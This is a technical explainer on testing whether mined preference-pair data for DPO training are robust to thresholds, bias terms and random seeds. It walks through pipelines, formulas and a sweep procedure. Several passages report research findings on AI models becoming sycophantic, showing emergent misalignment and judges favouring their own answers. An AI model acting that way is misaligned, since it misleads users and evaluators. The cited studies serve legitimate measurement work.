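# Testing whether automatically mined preference data are robust to thresholds, bias terms and random seeds

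## How preference pairs are mined, and where thresholds and bias terms enter

Preference mining means automatically building training examples that teach a language model which of two responses to prefer. A program gathers several responses to the same prompt, uses a *scorer* to rate each one, and keeps pairs in which one response scored clearly higher than the other. The scorer can be a reward model (a network trained to predict human judgements), a second language model acting as judge, a checklist, a suite of software tests or the votes of website users. Because nobody has to read two answers side by side, a developer can build hundreds of thousands of pairs cheaply.

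Someone still has to choose the settings for automatic mining. A *threshold* is a cut-off in the mining rule. It can be a minimum score for the preferred response, a maximum score for the other one, or a minimum gap between them. A *bias term* is a constant that the designer adds to the scores of one kind of response, or to one side of a comparison, before applying the thresholds. It is different from a systematic error by the scorer, such as overrating long answers. A *seed* is the number that fixes a random process, such as the sampling of responses. Mined data are robust, roughly, if reasonable changes to these settings don't change the conclusions. Testing robustness requires some knowledge of where each setting acts.

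### From a pair to a training signal

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). Most methods that train on such pairs start from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns hidden quality scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

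Here $r(x,y)$ is the quality score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$, the logistic function, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that comparisons can therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant.

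Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They begin with an older objective: maximise the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before preference training. The best possible model under that objective has a closed form,

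$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But it depends on the prompt alone, both responses share it, and it drops out of the difference that Bradley–Terry needs. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measure how far the log-probability of a response has moved from its value under the reference model. The loss is then

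$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs. Call the quantity inside $\sigma$ the margin. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and that training so far has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The margin is then $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, the model's implied chance of ranking the pair correctly is 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

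The miner's scores do not appear in this formula. Plain DPO uses the fact that $y_w$ beat $y_l$, but not by how much. The weight of a pair in each update depends on the model's current margin $m$, through the factor $\sigma(-m)$. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every margin is zero at the start of training, so every pair has weight ½. A pair that the judge separated by nine points then counts as much as one it separated by two. The weights differ later in training, but for reasons unrelated to the scorer. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an extreme example with two pairs. In one, the rewards differ by 10 and the model gives the right order about a 50% chance; in the other, the rewards barely differ and the model gives the right order an 8% chance. Their weights are 0.50 and 0.92, so the pair with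 almost equal rewards has nearly twice the weight of the other.

Some variants do use the gap. The method in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) fits the model's implied reward difference to the difference that a target reward model assigns. Plain DPO, however, uses scores only to determine the pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. If the candidate responses and the training setup are fixed, and pairs are built deterministically by rank, the scoring rule affects DPO only through the collection of pairs it produces. When the rule is a weighted sum of two scores, with weight $w$ on the first and 1 on the second, that collection stays constant over ranges of $w$ and changes only where two responses swap ranks. For example, suppose response A scores 0 on the first measure and 3 on the second, while response B scores 1 on both. A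 ranks higher when $w$ is below 2, and B ranks higher when it is above 2. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 1.9 therefore leaves the training data unchanged, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 swaps the chosen and rejected responses.

Mined labels also don't quite fit the Bradley–Terry model. The model assumes that the worse response sometimes wins, but a fixed rule applied to fixed scores never selects it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a dataset only if each response can be assigned a positive number such that, for every pair, the ratio of the two numbers equals the ratio of how often each response wins. If one response always wins, no finite scores can meet this condition. In DPO, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of steps largely determine how far training separates the two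 responses.

### The pipeline, step by step

The main example here is the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of language models from the Japanese LLM-jp project and describes a typical current pipeline.

1. The builder collects prompts. LLM-jp drew most of its prompts at random from the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. Randomness enters with this draw.

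2. The model writes several responses to each prompt: four for LLM-jp, at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls how freely the model departs from its likeliest wording). A new seed at this point yields new texts, and everything downstream changes with them.

3. The scorer assigns numbers. LLM-jp had another model, gpt-oss-120b, grade each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. A judge that samples its own output can grade the same response differently on a second run, so this step may be random too.

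4. The builder adds any bias terms. LLM-jp describes none. Given the scores, this step involves no chance.

5. The builder applies thresholds. For helpfulness data LLM-jp required a best score above 6 and a gap of at least 2; for safety data, a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. It also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep length from standing in for quality.

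6. The builder chooses among the eligible pairs. LLM-jp took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and broke ties at random with a fixed seed. Fixing the seed makes the choice repeatable. It doesn't make the choice less arbitrary, and with only ten possible grades ties are probably common.

7. The builder limits reuse, so that one prompt or one response can't dominate. LLM-jp allowed up to two rejected responses per prompt when the lowest scores tied.

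8. Training begins, and a last seed fixes the order in which the model meets the pairs.

Steps 5 and 6 can run in either order, but the order affects which prompts yield a pair. LLM-jp picked the best and worst responses first and filtered afterwards. A prompt whose best–worst pair breaks the length limit therefore yields nothing, even if the second-best response would have made an acceptable pair. Applying the thresholds before selecting the pair would have kept the prompt.

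*Q-Reflector* (2026), which studies software agents that check whether their own clicks worked, uses a pass/fail scorer instead of graded scores. A response passes if its final verdict matches an audited label. The paper sampled five responses per input at temperature 0.8, kept at most the first two failures, and paired each with a randomly drawn success. This produced 559 pairs from 880 recorded screen transitions. Inputs whose five responses all passed or all failed produced no pairs, so the number of pairs depends on how often the model is right as well as on the mining rule. The scorer would also miss a bad explanation behind a correct verdict.

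In online DPO, the whole sequence repeats during training, with responses from the current or a recent version of the model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies an online setup in which the program forms candidate pairs and selects some of them before a language model judges which response in each pair is better.

### A general rule

Most of these schemes are special cases of one rule. Let $s_i$ be the score of response $i$ and $b_i$ its bias term. Keep the pair $(i, j)$, with $i$ chosen and $j$ rejected, if all three conditions hold:

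$$s_i + b_i \ge F, \qquad s_j + b_j \le C, \qquad (s_i + b_i) - (s_j + b_j) \ge \delta$$

$F$ is the minimum score for the chosen response, $C$ is the maximum score for the rejected one, and $\delta$ is the minimum gap between them. LLM-jp's helpfulness rule requires a chosen score above 6, which means $F = 7$ because scores are whole numbers. It sets $\delta = 2$ and has no ceiling or bias term. A pass/fail scorer is equivalent to setting $F = 1$ and $C = 0$, which makes the gap condition redundant.

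Now give both responses the same bias $b$. In the third condition it cancels:

$$(s_i + b) - (s_j + b) = s_i - s_j$$

The bias term stays in the other two conditions, which become $s_i \ge F - b$ and $s_j \le C - b$. Adding a point to every response is the same as lowering both the floor and the ceiling by a point. Under the LLM-jp rule, a pair with scores of 6 and 3 fails because 6 is below the floor. If each response gets an extra point, the pair passes with scores of 7 and 4. If the rule also had a ceiling of 3, the same bonus would exclude a pair with scores of 8 and 3, because the rejected response would then score 4. In both cases the bias changes whether the pair enters the dataset but leaves its score gap the same, so a log of score gaps would not show the bias.

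When the biases differ, the gap condition becomes $s_i - s_j \ge \delta - (b_i - b_j)$. A bonus for one kind of response makes it easier for that kind to be chosen and harder for it to be rejected. Once the bonus exceeds $\delta$, the rule can keep pairs in which the chosen response had the lower raw score. The designer may want this, for example to favour answers in a particular format, but the label then no longer reflects the scorer's ranking. A bias added to the chosen side of every comparison, regardless of the kind of response, lowers the floor and the required gap by the same amount.

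The cancellation depends on $\delta$ being constant, which it isn't always. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on small models that read text from images, requires a gap of 200 points if the better response scores at least 900, but 400 if it scores between 800 and 900. Responses scoring 890 and 600 fail because they differ by only 290. Adding a bonus of 20 to both scores leaves the gap unchanged but raises the better response to 910, so the pair passes.

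Relative thresholds, by contrast, move with the scores. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a preference dataset called UltraMix from five public ones. They first kept pairs with good prompts in which an independent reward model agreed that the chosen response was better. They then required the chosen response's reward to exceed the 25th percentile of its source dataset, or the 80th if the dataset contained only code. Adding a constant to every score in a source moves the percentile by the same amount, so the selection stays the same. Adding a constant to only some responses' scores does change the selection, because the favoured responses rise above the cut-off and push others below it. In both cases, the share that passes stays near 75% (or 20% for code) by construction, so a steady pair count at this step is not evidence that the selection is robust.

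*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sets its cut-offs relative to each prompt, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that prompt's responses ($\sigma$ is not the logistic function here). It takes a chosen response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu - 2\sigma$, rather than the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. Adding the same bias to all of a prompt's rewards shifts $\mu$ but not $\sigma$, so it doesn't change which pair is selected.

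### A current rule in full

A more elaborate rule comes from Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, a team at Huawei that trains vision–language models, which answer questions about images. Their scorer is a rubric: a checklist that stronger models write for each image and question. Some criteria are *essential*, covering the core of what the user wanted, and others are *additional*. Each carries a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A judge model gives a response no credit, half credit or full credit (0, 0.5 or 1) on each criterion. The judge runs three times, the median counts, and the reward is the sum of credits times weights. The model under training writes 32 responses per prompt, and five rules then decide which pairs to keep:

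1. The chosen response must have full credit on the essential criteria, except that half credit on one of them is acceptable. Responses that loop or mix languages can't be chosen.
2. The rejected response must have no credit on at least one essential criterion, or half credit on at least two.
3. The reward of the chosen response must exceed that of the rejected one by at least $\delta$, which Yu and colleagues set to 5 by experience.
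4. Of all pairs that meet these conditions for a prompt, keep the four with the largest reward difference.
5. No response may appear in more than two pairs.

The first two rules are a floor and a ceiling, as in the general rule, but they apply to the essential criteria instead of the total, and there is no bias term. Every response that isn't garbled therefore qualifies as either preferred or rejected, and half a credit on a single criterion can switch it from one to the other. Still, Yu and colleagues report that without the first two rules, the trained model's average on their in-house benchmark fell from 61.01 to 58.36.

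The third rule is strict enough to drop a pair in which one response is flawless and the other fails a single criterion of the highest weight. Yu and colleagues give weight 3 to elements where any omission is a definitive error, but one such failure lowers the score by only 3 points, short of the required 5. Because the total is a plain sum, a $\delta$ of 5 is more than half the maximum score when a rubric's weights add up to 8, but a fifth when they add up to 25. A rubric whose weights add up to less than 5 can't produce any pairs.

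An invented example shows how the last three rules interact. Suppose three responses qualify as chosen, with rewards of 20, 18 and 16, and three as rejected, with rewards of 6, 9 and 12. The third rule removes one of the nine possible pairs (16 against 12, a gap of 4). The four largest remaining gaps are 14, 12, 11 and 10, but the response with reward 6 appears in three of those pairs. If the program works down the list and skips any pair that breaks the reuse limit, it drops 16 against 6 and takes 18 against 9, a gap of 9. Here $\delta$ could rise from 5 to 9 without changing the kept pairs. The threshold affects which pairs are kept only for prompts with too few well-separated responses, which may well be a minority when each prompt has 32 responses.

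### Pairs mined from votes

Before language-model judges were good enough to use, builders took their scores from websites. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, needed millions of comparisons to pre-train a preference model, a network that learns to score text, and found them on StackExchange, where users vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Their score for an answer was

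$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if accepted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $-1$ for answers whose votes were negative. For each question they sampled two answers with distinct scores, skipped the question if there were none, and ended up with 5.8 million training pairs.

The extra point for acceptance is a bias term in the strict sense, a constant that the designers chose for one kind of response, and it is easy to work out what it does. The logarithm puts everything from 5 to 10 upvotes at a score of 3 and everything from 11 to 21 at 4, so one point is worth roughly a doubling of votes. Take an accepted answer with 6 upvotes and a rival with 9. Without the bonus they tie and form no pair; with it, the accepted answer wins 4 to 3. Against a rival with 12 upvotes the accepted answer would have lost 3 to 4, and the bonus produces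 a tie that removes the pair. Against 30 upvotes it loses either way. Because scores are whole numbers and the bonus is exactly one, it can create pairs and delete pairs but can never reverse one. A bonus of two could: the answer with 6 upvotes would then beat the one with 12. (A change in the bonus also alters which answers are eligible for the random draw, so the sampled dataset can shift by more than the directly affected pairs.)

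Askell and colleagues also built 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit by treating the comment with more upvotes as the better one. This favors early comments, which collect more votes because more people see them. To address this, the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) uses pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was posted later. Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who describe 385,563 such pairs from 18 Reddit forums in the dataset card, argue that the later comment's lead can't come from a head start.

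The card contradicts itself about the order of the comments. According to its list of inclusion rules, the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other, which would keep exactly the suspect pairs. But the card's own rationale has the preferred comment coming second, and one of its data fields records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023), an outside description of the dataset, also has the later response as the winner. The wording of the rule is almost certainly a slip, but anyone who re-implemented the dataset from it would mine the wrong pairs.

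SHP also sets minimum scores of 10 for posts and 2 for comments. Posts must be unedited text from before 2023 and not marked as adult content. Comments by moderators, deleted users or the post's author don't count. To keep a few popular threads from dominating the data, the builders collected at most 50 comments per post, which still allows up to 1,225 pairs from one thread.

SHP records the ratio between the two comments' scores for every pair but sets no minimum. The Stanford card suggests that users consider training only on pairs above some ratio, for example 2, with no more than five pairs per post. A ratio of 2 is a gap of 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so this optional filter is similar to the StackExchange rule. Unlike a threshold on the difference between scores, a ratio threshold is affected by a constant added to both scores. Reddit scores already contain such a constant, because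 a comment starts at 1 before anyone votes. Two comments with 4 and 2 net votes have a ratio of exactly 2, but their Reddit scores are 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.67, so the pair fails the cut-off. The constant has the most effect in threads with few votes. SHP's successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, combines Reddit and StackExchange data and holds between one and ten million examples.

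## Three views of what makes a mined training signal robust

Papers on mined training data rarely define robustness. Researchers change a setting, repeat a measurement and report that the result held. Some compare the mined data, some compare the models trained on those data, and some look for evidence from outside the pipeline. Each kind of test implies a view of what robustness is, but researchers seldom argue for that view because they are usually defending a particular method. The three views below are therefore reconstructed from the tests they run.

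Suppose a builder adopts LLM-jp's minimum gap of 2 points for helpfulness data, and a critic asks why 2.

### The dataset view

The builder could mine again with gaps of 1 and 3, then compare the pairs. If the three datasets are much the same, the choice of 2 hardly mattered. Even if the builder had tried many cut-offs and published the one that worked best, the search would then have gained little.

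There is a good theoretical argument for this view. The proposition in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* implies that two settings that produce identical pairs also produce the same DPO run, other things being equal, so there is no need to train on both. Comparing the data also doesn't depend on any one model. Other people will use a published preference dataset with models and training methods that its builder never tried, so a comparison of the data is more informative to them than a test on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

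Testing different thresholds also takes little computation. *Privacy Washing* (2026) describes a system that mines privacy policies for statements that contradict each other. One model scores how strongly two statements conflict, and a panel of judges confirms or rejects the candidates. Because the system had saved its scores, raising the conflict cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 required no new runs. Confirmed contradictions fell from 32 to 29 in one collection of policies and from 79 to 76 in the other. A second cut-off sets how similar two statements must be before the judges see them. Raising it increased the share of candidates that the judges confirmed from 11.9% to 19.5% in one collection and left it roughly steady in the other. Testing a lower similarity cut-off would require new judgements, because the judges never saw the pairs below the original one.

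*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a benchmark. It keeps automatically generated questions whose "fitness", a score for how well they draw out biased answers, passes a threshold. The authors moved that threshold from 1.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25 and recalculated every model's average. The ranking of the models stayed almost entirely the same, and they conclude that their findings don't depend on a specific threshold.

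The theoretical argument covers only identical datasets, which real sweeps almost never produce. Extending it to datasets that are "much the same" requires someone to decide how many pairs can differ, and that can't be determined from the data alone.

### The outcome view

On the outcome view, preference data matter because of how they affect a model's behavior, so the builder should train a model on the data from each setting and check whether the models behave alike. Changing many pairs may be harmless if most of the dataset trains the same behavior, but losing a few may be serious if they were the only ones that trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

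*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of harmless change. Its method repeats DPO over several rounds. In each round, GPT-4o rates responses, and a pair qualifies if its ratings differ by a minimum margin. Raising the margin from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs by almost 99%, from 148,764 to 1,815, but the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o moved by at most 2.4 percentage points. In a separate experiment, variants that removed other parts of the method, such as the reference answers from GPT-4o, scored 6 to 10 points lower. The signal is therefore fragile on the dataset view but robust on the outcome view. However, every result is a single run, so chance variation of a few points could have produced the 2.4-point difference or hidden a larger one.

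The same thing can happen when the pairs are used only for evaluation. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activations reveal which of several possible next tokens leads to a better final result. The test had 5,515 pairs with no minimum difference in value and 729 with the main minimum of 0.08. The activation-based predictors beat both baselines at every minimum tested.

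Other outcome tests show that the cut-off does matter. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a large Chinese preference dataset, chose its minimum score gap by drawing 1,000 queries, filtering the pairs at several thresholds, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. Scores on the benchmark AlignBench generally rose up to a threshold of 2.0 and gradually declined beyond it. This is a sensible basis for choosing 2.0, and the slow decline suggests that a nearby value would not have done much harm, but the scores still depended on the threshold. By contrast, *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) reports only negligible changes in the trained models when the selection threshold for fine-tuning examples moved from 0.6 to 0.8, though it tested just three values.

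Outcome tests take a lot of compute, and their results depend on the model and benchmark. A benchmark too crude to distinguish good models from bad ones would make every mining rule look robust.

### The validity view

Both kinds of test can give stable results even when the signal is wrong. Suppose the scorer overrates long answers, so that the longer answer usually wins by 4 points. It then usually wins whether the required gap is 1, 2 or 3 points. Models trained on any of these datasets learn to write long answers, and they all do well if the judge grading them also overrates long answers. On the validity view, the builder must check the pairs against evidence that doesn't come from the scorer, such as human judgements or problems with known answers.

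Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far language-model judges can be consistent without being correct. They had judges compare the same responses several times and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement with itself. Its position bias was 0.192, which means that it favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination in a milder form (0.988 and 0.125). Of the 16 judges that took both tests, only these two met the paper's definition of consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the response in position A would have perfect reliability and the worst possible position bias. Position bias doesn't affect a judge that grades each response separately, as LLM-jp's did, but such a judge can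 have other biases.

Changing the judge may not help if it is asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to catch AI agents asserting falsehoods. It flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's accurate report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. The error was more common under one of the conditions the researchers wanted to compare, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

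Results can also be consistently bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used a separately trained reward model to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, then fine-tuned models on the winners. One test measured sycophancy, meaning whether a model agrees with a user who gives the wrong greatest common divisor of two numbers. Across four models and five seeds, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. The average increase was small, at 1.5 percentage points, and the models had already been made sycophantic on purpose. Still, agreement across models and seeds would have been poor evidence that the selection was sound. The researchers could see the problem because the correct answer to an arithmetic question doesn't depend on the reward model.

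Independent evidence is often hard to find. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o both to rate the training responses and to judge the finished models. They acknowledge the risk, citing work in which judges were biased towards models trained on data from the judge itself. A second reward model is a cheaper check than human labels. When Djuhera and colleagues applied one to popular preference datasets, the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. Such disagreements are far too common to ignore, but they don't show which scorer is wrong, and two scorers trained on similar data may make the same error.

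### Stable in what respect?

People who agree on what to compare can still disagree on what counts as no change, as another experiment by Africa and Mani shows. They studied *consistency training*, which trains a model to give consistent answers, often by fine-tuning it on a selection of its own outputs. Some of their models had first learned to give risky financial advice and then showed emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well beyond the topic of the training. GPT-4o graded how well each response aligned with human values, from 0 to 100, and a response below 30 counted as misaligned. To check whether their results depended on the choice of 30, Africa and Mani used the same half a million grades to recalculate the results of 75 training runs at five cut-offs. These cut-offs are for evaluating models, not for mining pairs, but the same reasoning applies to mining.

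| Cut-off for "misaligned" | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 |

Misalignment fell in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off, but the average reduction was about four times as large at a cut-off of 40 as at 20. Africa and Mani call the finding extremely robust, which is fair if the finding is that misalignment fell. But elsewhere in the paper they ask whether training changes misalignment by more than a set amount, such as 5 points. The average change doesn't exceed 5 points at cut-offs of 20, 25 and 30 but does at 35 and 40, so a claim that the reduction was large enough to matter would depend on the cut-off.

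They also infer from the growing effect that training mainly removes borderline responses, those with grades between 20 and 40. The averages don't establish this. A higher cut-off counts more responses as misaligned before training too, which leaves more to remove. If training eliminated a quarter of the bad responses at every grade, a starting rate of 6% would fall by 1.5 points and a starting rate of 28% by 7. (These starting rates are invented, but the reported changes could arise in this way.)

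However, the repeated rows suggest that GPT-4o gave most of its grades in multiples of ten. If so, cut-offs of 25 and 30 select the same responses, as do 35 and 40, and the five settings are effectively three. The cut-off also matters less than the choice of runs. With a cut-off of 30 in both, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of the 160 runs in the main analysis and 97% of the 75 runs in the sensitivity check.

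Other papers use "stable" differently. In the benchmark of bias-eliciting questions, the models' ranking stayed the same while their scores changed with the threshold. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives extra weight to pairs that are hard for a reward model to separate, and tests thresholds of 3, 5, 7 and 10 for what counts as hard. The results fluctuated but performance stayed high, which the paper presents as proof that the method is not brittle. This supports the claim that every tested threshold works, but not that they all work equally well.

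*Not Worth Another Token* (2026), which studies research agents that discard unhelpful documents, gives a more explicit criterion. It defines a stable region as the largest unbroken range of tested thresholds, around the published value, over which quality stays within 2% of the published result. The test covers only ten queries, and the 2% limit is a judgment call, but readers can at least see what would have counted as failure.

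Oh (2026), in *Position*, draws similar distinctions for claims that one model beats another. A better average doesn't imply a meaningful difference, wins on most tasks, or a ranking that survives the removal of a few datasets. Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of these tests. When Oh varied the tests' thresholds on a 57-subject knowledge benchmark, the failure rates for individual tests changed substantially, but the overall share of fragile comparisons stayed above 30%.

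### Where the views part

Four questions decide how much weight each view deserves:

1. **Do steady totals mean the same pairs?** Many builders report how many pairs survive each setting, which is easier than comparing the pairs themselves. But a bias term could admit 500 pairs and remove 500 others without changing the total. If this is common, a steady count does little for the dataset view.

2. **Does a larger gap mean a better signal?** If it does, a builder can raise the threshold and expect cleaner data at the cost of fewer examples. The decline beyond 2.0 in the COIG-P experiment suggests a limit. If the relationship is weak or reverses, score gaps can't stand in for a training run, which favours the outcome view.

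3. **Do all the settings share an error?** A sweep over thresholds usually keeps the same scorer, so its mistakes can carry through every setting. More judges may not fix this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that majority voting does not reliably improve accuracy, because language-model judges tend to err together. The more errors the settings share, the stronger the case for the validity view.

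4. **Do the effects of settings exceed the effects of seeds?** *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences from partly labelled data, offers a useful model here. Its authors varied a confidence threshold, averaged each result over the same five seeds and plotted the spread; accuracy changed little. Without such repeats, a 2-point difference between settings could be a real effect or an ordinary difference between two runs. The dataset view faces a further problem, because a new sampling seed can leave few identical pairs to compare.

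## How to run a perturbation sweep

A perturbation sweep repeats the mining with settings varied around their chosen values and records what changes. If the builder has saved the scores, most of the sweep is arithmetic on them. It is harder to decide beforehand what result would matter and to know which candidates the sweep can't cover.

### State the conclusion first

A claim that the data are "robust" is too vague to test. "Models trained on these pairs beat the baseline by at least 3 points" is better, because a lead of only 2 points at any reasonable setting would disprove it. A builder who publishes only a dataset might claim that the bias term never overrules the scorer, which would be disproved by a single pair in which the chosen response has the lower raw score.

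The conclusion also determines which cases to test. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured whether language-model judges favour their own answers. They paired answers of equal quality, defined as scores within a tolerance ε of 0.25 on a ten-point scale, and calculated the share of pairs in which a judge picked its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer when both came from other models, and treated a difference above 0.08 as substantial bias.

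To check the choice of ε, Yang and colleagues recalculated the bias of two of their 20 models, the ones with the strongest bias in each direction. Widening ε to 0.75 moved LongCat-Flash-Chat from 0.307 to 0.266 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from −0.228 to −0.196, so both stayed far from the 0.08 cut-off. But three other models had biases of 0.090, 0.095 and 0.100. If these fell by 13%, as LongCat's did, the lowest would drop to 0.078, just below the cut-off. If they fell by 0.041, the absolute size of LongCat's drop, all three would end up below it. The sweep is good evidence that LongCat favours itself, but to test the classification of judges, Yang and colleagues needed to recalculate the bias of the three models near the cut-off.

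### Save every score and reproduce the default

The builder needs a log of every candidate response, including those the pipeline discarded. Each entry should have identifiers for the prompt and the response, the raw score before any bias term, the topic, the type of response and the stage, if any, at which the pipeline dropped it. The log should also record the exact version and prompt of the scorer. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) had two judges grade identical responses from a fine-tuned model. The rate of misaligned responses was 3.72% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini. If a provider updated the scorer halfway through a sweep, the resulting change in scores could easily be mistaken for the effect of a threshold.

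Before changing any setting, the builder should apply the rule at its default values and check that it reproduces the dataset. In *Privacy Washing*, which mined privacy policies for contradictions, 30 of the 293 pairs that the judges assessed in the newer collection had come through a cache from an earlier version of the pipeline, and the final rule would have discarded them all. The judges confirmed 8 of these 30 (26.7%) as contradictions, compared with 25 of the other 263 (9.5%), so the final rule was removing a kind of pair that the judges confirmed almost three times as often. In the older collection, mismatched identifiers kept all 4,975 extracted statements from receiving the human annotations that should have guided their labelling. The program raised no error, and only a later audit revealed the mistake.

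The procedure, using the general rule with floor $F$, ceiling $C$, minimum gap $\delta$ and bias terms $b$, looks like this:

```
MINE(log, F, C, delta, b):
    for each prompt:
        for each response i:
            adj[i] = raw[i] + b[type of i]
        eligible = all (i, j) where adj[i] >= F
                                and adj[j] <= C
                                and adj[i] - adj[j] >= delta
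        keep SELECT(eligible)     # original tie-breaks and reuse limits

write down the conclusion and the result that would overturn it
write down the values to try for each setting

base = MINE(log, default settings)
stop if base differs from the dataset in use

for each combination of settings:
    pairs = MINE(log, combination)
    record the measures, comparing pairs with base

for a few chosen combinations:
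    train on pairs
    train on random subsets of equal size
    check whether the conclusion still holds
```

For pipelines such as LLM-jp's, which filter after picking the best and worst responses, `SELECT` comes first. If the program breaks ties using random numbers drawn in sequence, filtering out one prompt changes the draw for every later prompt, and the sweep shows differences unrelated to the threshold. Deriving each draw from a fixed seed and the prompt's identifier avoids this.

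### Choosing step sizes

Many sweeps move each setting by a fixed percentage, such as 10% either way. This makes no sense for a floor or ceiling on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as the scores of most reward models. Suppose the floor is 2 and the sweep covers 1.8 to 2.2. Adding 100 to every score and to the floor doesn't change the mined pairs, but the sweep now covers 91.8 to 112.2, a range that may include the score of every response in the dataset.

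A minimum gap has a meaningful zero, since a gap of zero means equal scores, but varying it by a percentage can still mislead. If scores are whole numbers and the minimum gap is 2, lowering the minimum by 10% to 1.8 changes nothing, because any gap of at least 1.8 is also at least 2. Raising it by 10% to 2.2 has the same effect as raising it to 3, so the sweep tests only one new rule.

The same percentage change can also have very different effects on different thresholds. In *Privacy Washing*, raising the similarity cut-off by 10%, from 0.50 to 0.55, would remove about 40% of the confirmed contradictions, because their similarity lies in that range. Raising the conflict cut-off by 80% removed less than 10% of the findings in either collection.

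A better basis for the step is the noise in the scorer. The builder can score a few hundred responses twice and take the standard deviation of the differences between the first and second scores. Call it $D$. If the errors are independent, each single score has a noise of $D/\sqrt{2}$. A score gap involves two noisy scores, so its noise is

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{D}{\sqrt{2}} = D$$

This suggests steps of about $0.7D$ for a floor or ceiling and $D$ for a minimum gap. If $D$ is 0.6, for example, the builder might test minimum gaps of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6. Smaller steps are valid, but they test changes smaller than the variation from rerunning the scorer. If scores are whole numbers, the smallest useful step is 1, regardless of the noise.

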